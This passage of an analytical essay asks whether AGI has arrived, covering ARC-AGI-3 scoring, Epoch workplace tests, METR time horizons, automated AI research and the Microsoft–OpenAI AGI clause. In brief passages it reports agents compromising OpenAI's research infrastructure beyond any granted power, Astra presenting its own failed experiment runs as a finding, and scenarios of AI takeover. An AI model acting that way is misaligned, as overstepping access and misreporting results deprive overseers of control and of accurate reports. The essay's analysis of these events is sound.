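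Both setups are defensible. ARC Prize wants to compare all companies' models under the same minimal conditions, which give each model everything it needs to solve the games as long as it takes good notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do this. OpenAI answers that its products keep their reasoning, so a test that discards it measures something no customer uses. The disagreement is again about whether to test a model alone or with its tools, and here that choice changes the score by 36 points at the same effort setting.

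In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and combat planners for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this. Under the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

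### Why a perfect score was not proof

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines and admits it was wrong. OpenAI estimates that the average person tested would score only 48 per cent on the public games, so a score near 100 is well beyond ordinary human performance. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

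The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests this for one kind of skill. Its games have a fixed goal and always respond to an action in the same way, but neither may be true of a new job or a scientific problem. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a score close to the maximum would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because AGI is general.

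The test makes more sense as a necessary condition for AGI. A system that cannot learn a simple game without instructions lacks something that people have, so a low score is good evidence against AGI, while a high score removes only that objection. ARC Prize describes the whole series similarly, as a way of measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. But passing the latest test doesn't establish that the gap has closed.

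### What nobody had tested

The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had already said that AGI was here. The report compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

Astra had many test results, but they were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra had no results on some of the classic proposed tests. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the second of which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The society noted that Astra had not been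 directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence either.

Part of the reason is that some old tests need a body. In the coffee test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, which Goertzel mentioned, a robot has to graduate from university. Astra can't make coffee, but that counts against it only if AGI includes physical work, which most recent definitions leave out. But the Turing test needs only a keyboard. Someone could have run it on Astra in an afternoon, and the fact that nobody did suggests that few people still expected the result to change anyone's mind.

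The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the solution was still under independent scrutiny. OpenAI said a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. Even if the proof holds, it is evidence of OpenAI's progress, but not evidence that Astra could have found it.

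### Criteria fixed in advance

One way to avoid arguments after the event is to write down the criteria beforehand. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did this at the end of 2024, when they made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, and AGI Society reports that they regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In short, the tasks are:

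1. watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh;
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies without making anything up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
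7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition;
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The list is broad. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task and Astra's work on Navier–Stokes to the tenth, but success with some games and one proof would not establish success with "almost any" game and "arbitrary" proofs. The bet has more than a year left.

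Tasks 7 to 9 require work at the level of the most celebrated people in a field. A system that did everything else perfectly but failed these three would score seven and lose. To pass, a system must therefore produce at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which almost no human has done. Judges can count lines of code, but they would have to rely on taste to decide whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

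Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has tried to write criteria that depend less on judgement. Its 2020 question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition; score at least 90 per cent on a hard set of Winograd schemas; match the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam; and learn to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A stricter question requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, score highly on fixed sets of exam and programming questions, and, given suitable robotic hardware, assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions.

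These terms are exact but dated. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, so forecasters have to imagine what its judges would have accepted. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games are too short to meet the two-hour requirement. The Ferrari requirement makes robotics a condition of AGI, so software that could do every office job would not qualify. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents people from changing them later, but others can still reject them.

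### Real work at one office

Epoch AI tests models on the work that its own staff do, rather than on a single task meant to stand for general intelligence, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

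Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65 per cent therefore does not mean that a model can do 65 per cent of the job. In one case, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. These errors wasted the experiment, however competent the rest of the write-up was.

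In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* with six models, some of them newer, and again none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 had set a record on that index days earlier (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The benchmark results therefore did not indicate how much the two models would differ at office work, or that both would fall short of the standard.

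About eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the group's staff are probably better than the typical professional, so a model could fail these tasks and still match the median worker. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed simple chart-making from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps dropping such tasks, this selection will nearly guarantee that models fail most of those that remain. The average scores and the descriptions of the mistakes are therefore better evidence than the count of zero.

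### Weak tests or a moving standard

Two common explanations for why passing these tests has settled so little are that the tests measured too little and that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser reports that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, but that AI companies now tend to try to erase it.

A short exam can tell an employer a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Burnham calls this the "magic ingredient" behind any test of AGI, since doing well on one task has to be strong evidence of doing well on others. That link can fail in machines, particularly when developers train them on material that resembles the test. Krakauer notes that AI laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, which then become useless and need replacing within months. Burnham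 suggests using two hidden tests from unrelated areas, such as video games and dull temporary office work, and checking whether scores rise together. He admits that a developer might still, by chance, have bought training material that resembles one of the tests.

Experience supports this account. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski says in the same discussion that in 2020 he would have expected enormous economic effects from an AI that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems that a web search cannot solve. Models have since reached that score, but the effects were much smaller. Burnham thinks people had read too much into the benchmark, since answering self-contained questions is only part of a scientist's work. Epoch found a similar gap between tidy and open-ended tasks in its tests.

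Some critics have moved the standard too. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a striking complaint from a pioneer of the field, because doing what a capable person can do was once the goal. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Most people would fail those tests, so failing them would not show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

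The charge is often mistaken, though. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write one definition of AGI, the score out of 100, and then arguing from the ten tasks instead. But the ten tasks are almost a year older than the score. Forrester makes a stronger point when it says that several of them look more like superintelligence, but Marcus had endorsed both standards before seeing Astra and chose the harder one. ARC Prize likewise published its caveat before any model came close, and philosophers were objecting as early as 1964 that human judges are too easy to fool.

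These tests therefore failed to settle the question more because they were weak than because critics changed their definitions of AGI. The clearest evidence is that models with excellent scores still make mistakes that would disqualify a person from the job, however AGI is defined. This explanation will become less convincing as models begin to do ordinary work acceptably, as Fable 5.1 already does with simple charts. Critics who still deny that models are AGI will then have to base their case increasingly on abilities that most people lack.

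## Whether there is a threshold to find

Better definitions and tests would help if AGI had a natural threshold, like the boiling point of water, which exists whether or not anyone can measure it. They would help less if AI's abilities and effects grew without reaching any point that differed in kind from those around it. Any line would then be a convention, like the legal age of adulthood. Conventions can work well, but the parties have to agree on one, and rival states would find that harder if they had no factual basis for choosing one line over another.

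### The argument that nothing happens at AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor believe there is no threshold to find. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use tools while it reasoned. Some commentators had called o3 a kind of AGI, and others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor asked why, if AGI was so momentous, its arrival wasn't obvious.

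One argument against looking for a threshold is that the economy would look much the same the day after a model crossed it. A new model has economic effects only when people use it, and before that companies have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work. Laws may have to change as well. This process, called diffusion, took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades.

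Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. An AI that can plan a factory has a capability, and it gains power when someone lets it order the materials and direct the builders. Since people decide how much power to grant, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humanity must lose control once capability reaches some critical level.

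They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's effects also depend on how it spreads and on the choices people make. Nobody knows on the day a company releases a model whether it will have transformative effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this argument to US-China rivalry. They expect abilities to spread quickly between countries, so a lead of a few months would matter little if the effects take decades. They add that a government trying to build AGI could not tell when it had succeeded or how much more to spend. But they explicitly leave military AI out of the essay, which limits what it can show about deterrence. A cyberattack, for example, can take effect without the economy first reorganising.

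### How the argument has held up

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) provides some support for the claim about diffusion. It says that machines passed the popular version of the Turing test and that "not much about the world changed".

Inside AI companies, though, diffusion has been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Such tools probably spread most easily in an AI company, where staff work on computers and like new software, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals or building sites. But they suggest that slow diffusion would do little to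 prevent rapid change in AI research itself. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once systems had the necessary abilities.

Capability and power are less independent than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, because an AI that is good at hacking can use that capability to gain power. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People did take back control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but nobody had decided to give the agents that power.

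Restraint also had a limited effect on the overall pace of work. In August, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to confine the model to more secure environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent within a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed machines and made up about 85 per cent of the drop.

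Hindsight has not been much help in recognising AGI so far. Toner points out that serious people have dated its arrival to April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more away. Narayanan and Kapoor may have been too optimistic in suggesting that AGI would be recognisable in retrospect.

### Research that feeds on itself

As an important exception, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve itself in a way that led to "unbounded speedups", with some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for this. But they note that definitions of AGI do not capture this possibility, since a system could qualify as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying as AGI.

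The exception is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Companies often call the resulting process recursive self-improvement. Unlike a better steam engine, a better AI might design the next one. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

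Completely automating research might matter so much because human speed would no longer limit how fast it goes. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work in a research project almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then takes at least 1 − *s* of the original time, so research goes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work at most doubles the pace, automating 90 per cent allows up to a tenfold increase, and automating 99 per cent allows up to a hundredfold one.

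The formula gets steeper as automation increases, but it has no jump below 100 per cent. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes near full automation, though a great deal can come earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

For AI progress to accelerate itself, AI must also speed up research faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If later generations are no harder to develop, the next takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months however many generations follow. But if each generation is twice as hard to develop as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress does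 not accelerate.

Sceptics can point to other limits. Experiments need computing power, no matter how many artificial researchers design them. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some abilities may require real-world data, and that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and miss better ones.

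Automated research has already started to replace AGI as a corporate goal. Commenting on a report by OpenAI in September 2026, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison 2026). OpenAI announced that month that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI set the goal for the intern, measured its own progress and declared success. It also acknowledged in the report that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

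### Time horizons and unaided research

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simplified form, the curve is

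P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* is how sharply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

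Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks.

The models did worse on the tasks in the same update that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the results did not surprise him.

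OpenAI's data come from its researchers' actual work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those writing code for running models.

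A difference in the tasks may explain why models with a 27-hour horizon fail at more than half of tasks that take a few hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, whereas a researcher's request often assumes knowledge of earlier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data do, and 41 times as long as Google's. That comparison uses horizons estimated from an index of benchmark scores, not ones that METR measured, and some of the tasks that staff gave to agents may have been impossible. These problems make the exact ratios doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for all of such a large gap.

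The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

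Even an exact figure of two would not prove that progress was feeding on itself, because a company that adopts a good tool may speed up once and then continue at the new pace. Feedback would mean that the acceleration kept growing as the models improved, and one assessment cannot establish that.

### Smooth curves and sudden changes

METR's trend has no natural place for a threshold. The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so each stretch of the curve looks like the one before except in scale. If the trend continues, a 27-hour horizon will become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Nothing in the trend singles out a day, a week or a month, though these calendar units might be convenient places to draw a line.

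The position of the curve is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. The horizons were less robust. A systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would also shift the date on which a model crossed a fixed threshold by more than four months in either direction.

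Whether progress looks smooth or sudden also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same increase. Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

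None of this rules out a sudden change later. The trend has already become steeper, which someone extrapolating the earlier data would have missed. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but about 131 days since 2023, and the November estimate is closer to 110. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models.

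The calculation about automated research gives another reason for caution. Going from no automation to 50 per cent can double the pace of research, and so can going from 98 per cent to 99. One would expect years of modest acceleration whether or not a jump were coming.

Automated research, unlike AGI, can at least be quantified. Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for AI doubling its pace of progress. In August 2026 the company's public risk report stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, acknowledged that a higher figure was plausible, and contained an indicator from which METR calculated 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic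 risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading METR's later assessment of Anthropic, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

People can disagree about a numerical threshold too, and in this case they did for months after the models existed. But this dispute is narrower than the one about AGI, because the parties largely agree on what they are trying to measure, and better data could bring their estimates together.

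### Replacing AGI with specific milestones

Getting closer to AGI is like driving towards a region with vague boundaries. Suppose two passengers disagree by 100 miles about where the region begins. When the car is 1,000 miles from the nearer border, their estimates of the remaining distance differ by only a tenth. At 100 miles, one thinks the remaining journey is twice as long as the other does. When the car reaches the nearer border, one says they have arrived and the other says there are 100 miles to go. As AI improves, disagreement about how close AGI is can grow in the same way, even if everyone's definition stays the same.

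Toner thinks AI is now inside the region that "AGI" refers to, so the term is no longer useful for describing where AI is heading. She recommends that people who expect a dramatic change name the development that would cause it. Fully automated AI research might lead to very rapid growth in AI's abilities. AI as adaptable as people might cause massive and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could do without people, and conscious AI might deserve moral consideration. Naming the development makes it clearer what a person is worried about, but does not always provide a way to test whether it has happened. For example, scientists have no accepted way to tell whether an AI is conscious.

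Cotra has worked out the idea of self-sufficient AI in more detail. She proposes a milestone: a population of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. A highly capable model would not qualify if people still had to maintain its electricity supply. In early 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

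This milestone is far more concrete than AGI, and it includes deployment as well as ability. But nobody could run the decisive test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do some jobs and it is unclear whether machines could replace them. She also warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AI might take over while still relying on people for physical work. Forecasting the milestone could be useful, but a policy triggered by it could come too late.

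*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats AGI as a family of thresholds in three stages: what AI can do, how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society. The choice of threshold can change a forecast by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues stress that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

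They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Two of their examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent measures how often agents finish the short tasks that researchers choose to give them, so it can't be compared directly with the second trigger. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of the agents' output in August. The first trigger is easier to relate to METR's trend. If that trend continued, public models would reach a horizon of 80 working hours, or two weeks, around May 2027. They would still fail half the time at that length, on tasks tidier than most real projects, and a government would have to decide beforehand whether that counted.

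## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been achieved. The two companies rewrote the terms several times and appear to have dropped this condition in April 2026. They had expert lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and good reason to stay out of court, so their experience is useful evidence of how well AGI works as a legal trigger. The record is incomplete because the companies published only summaries of their agreements.

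### Rights to everything short of AGI

In July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to raise the money would have meant changing its focus, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". Microsoft would make money from technologies developed before AGI, while OpenAI's nonprofit would keep AGI itself.

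OpenAI's announcement described an AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person. The contract became public only in 2026, as a court exhibit. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge, a technology site, that it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's Charter. A machine could outperform ordinary workers at most paid jobs without being a world expert in anything, so it could have been AGI under the contract but not under the announcement.

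OpenAI gave its nonprofit board, on which Microsoft had no vote, the power to decide when the company had "attained AGI". Any AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to a page on OpenAI's website that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. Three of the six board members, Brockman, the chief executive Sam Altman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, ran the company. The others were Helen Toner and two technology entrepreneurs, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

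Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific but that he saw no legal obstacle. He was more concerned about the conflict of interest. When a nonprofit owns all of a business, no other shareholder can object to its decisions, but Microsoft had invested to make a profit and could lose a great deal if the board declared AGI. The companies had not published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell what evidence the board would need or whether Microsoft could challenge its decision.

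Later that month the board dismissed Altman, and he returned as chief executive four days later. A majority of the directors resigned. According to the *Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another of its founders, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had pressured them to do so. Within a week, different people had the power to decide whether OpenAI's technology was AGI, though the technology had not changed. Of the six, only Altman and D'Angelo are on the board now listed in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which no longer mentions a power to decide when AGI has arrived.

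### A test worth $100 billion

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), so by 2023 it had much more to lose. The two companies also signed a new agreement that year. The news site The Information reported its terms in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under this agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion.

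The figure came from OpenAI's structure, which capped the profits investors could take. It was the total OpenAI had promised its early backers, not an estimate of what an AGI could earn. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the profit threshold for AGI would have been half as high.

The test made sense as protection for an investor, because OpenAI's board could not cut Microsoft off until OpenAI had technology capable of repaying it in full. Reports differ on how the test worked. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter wording, so a system had to meet both. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes two separate triggers, a declaration by the board or a set level of profitability. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could keep using existing models after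 either trigger but risked losing later versions, and it could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. The Decoder also cites a source who said that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause had far less force before 2030 than most accounts suggested.

Accountants can check a profit test, which nobody can do with "most economically valuable work". But the reported wording makes the test harder to check because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money, so someone would have had to forecast whether its systems could earn it, given future prices, competitors and computing costs.

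Even a test of actual profits would have depended partly on OpenAI's own choices. In a 2018 document summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the company told potential investors that it was free to reinvest all its cash flow and "may never make a profit". It also warned them that it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", which would make profit an odd way to detect AGI.

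Profit is also a poor measure of general ability. Suppose two companies own identical models. One has no serious competitors and earns $100 billion, while the other competes with free alternatives and earns nothing. Under a profit test, only the first company has AGI. A narrow but popular product could also pass, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues rejected profit as a criterion. The test would also have lagged behind advances in ability, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder noted.

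Contracts often use a measure that differs from what the parties care about. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pay investors for taking on the risk of rare disasters. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A storm can be fierce at the weather station but cause the insurer few losses. The parties accept this mismatch because strong winds usually do cause losses and neither side can influence the reading. The $100 billion profit test is worse in both respects, because profit is only loosely related to general ability and OpenAI can influence its profit through its prices and spending.

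Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that a profit threshold may reward the companies for postponing AGI, being vague about what their systems can do or letting the definition drift. But postponement mainly suited Microsoft, while OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early because it stood to recover its rights. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to do so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The claims may be wrong, but they illustrate how the contract could distort the judgment of whether AGI had been achieved. Programming skill alone is weak evidence of general intelligence, but with a good enough legal argument it might have released OpenAI from its obligations.

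### A panel to check the declaration

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms as part of a restructuring that gave Microsoft about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit business. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

The new terms also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, the know-how for building the next model, only through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that happened sooner.

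Lockwood points out that the line between research and products was not entirely clear. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use as research, but said that research did not otherwise include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), presumably meaning the weights of models it intended to release. The distinction could matter a great deal, because a company may use its most capable model only internally for months, and Microsoft's right to that model might end years earlier than its right to a weaker one on sale.

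A verified declaration would therefore no longer have cut Microsoft off from AGI, but it would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Reuters put that share at about 20 per cent, so OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to declare AGI.

Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which The Decoder says it had previously agreed not to do until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power, which the companies could measure. OpenAI said these limits were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but did not publish the numbers.

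OpenAI did not say how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what evidence they would see or what test they would apply. The companies did not say whether they would follow the common practice in commercial arbitration, in which each side picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. They named no members in their two later announcements about the partnership, in February and April 2026, so it is unclear whether the panel ever existed.

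On the published terms, the expert panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it would have nothing to review if OpenAI built an AGI and didn't announce it. Microsoft could accept this because it kept its revenue share as long as nobody declared AGI. But nobody else could have inferred from the panel's silence how far OpenAI had got.

A panel takes the final decision away from a company that would profit from it, and it can end a dispute even if many people think it got the answer wrong. That may be all two businesses need. But the panel would still have needed a rule to apply, and the Charter wording leaves so much open that honest and competent members could have disagreed about the same system. The verdict would have depended on who was on the panel, so the companies would have carried their disagreement about definitions into the choice of members.

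Reuters compares this with biotechnology mergers, where a buyer often promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The regulator also relies on experts, but it has its own procedures and would have to judge the drug whether or not the merger took place. Microsoft and OpenAI had no such regulator, and their chief executives disagreed widely about what would count as AGI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 per cent. A panel using his test might have had to wait decades to confirm that AGI had been achieved.

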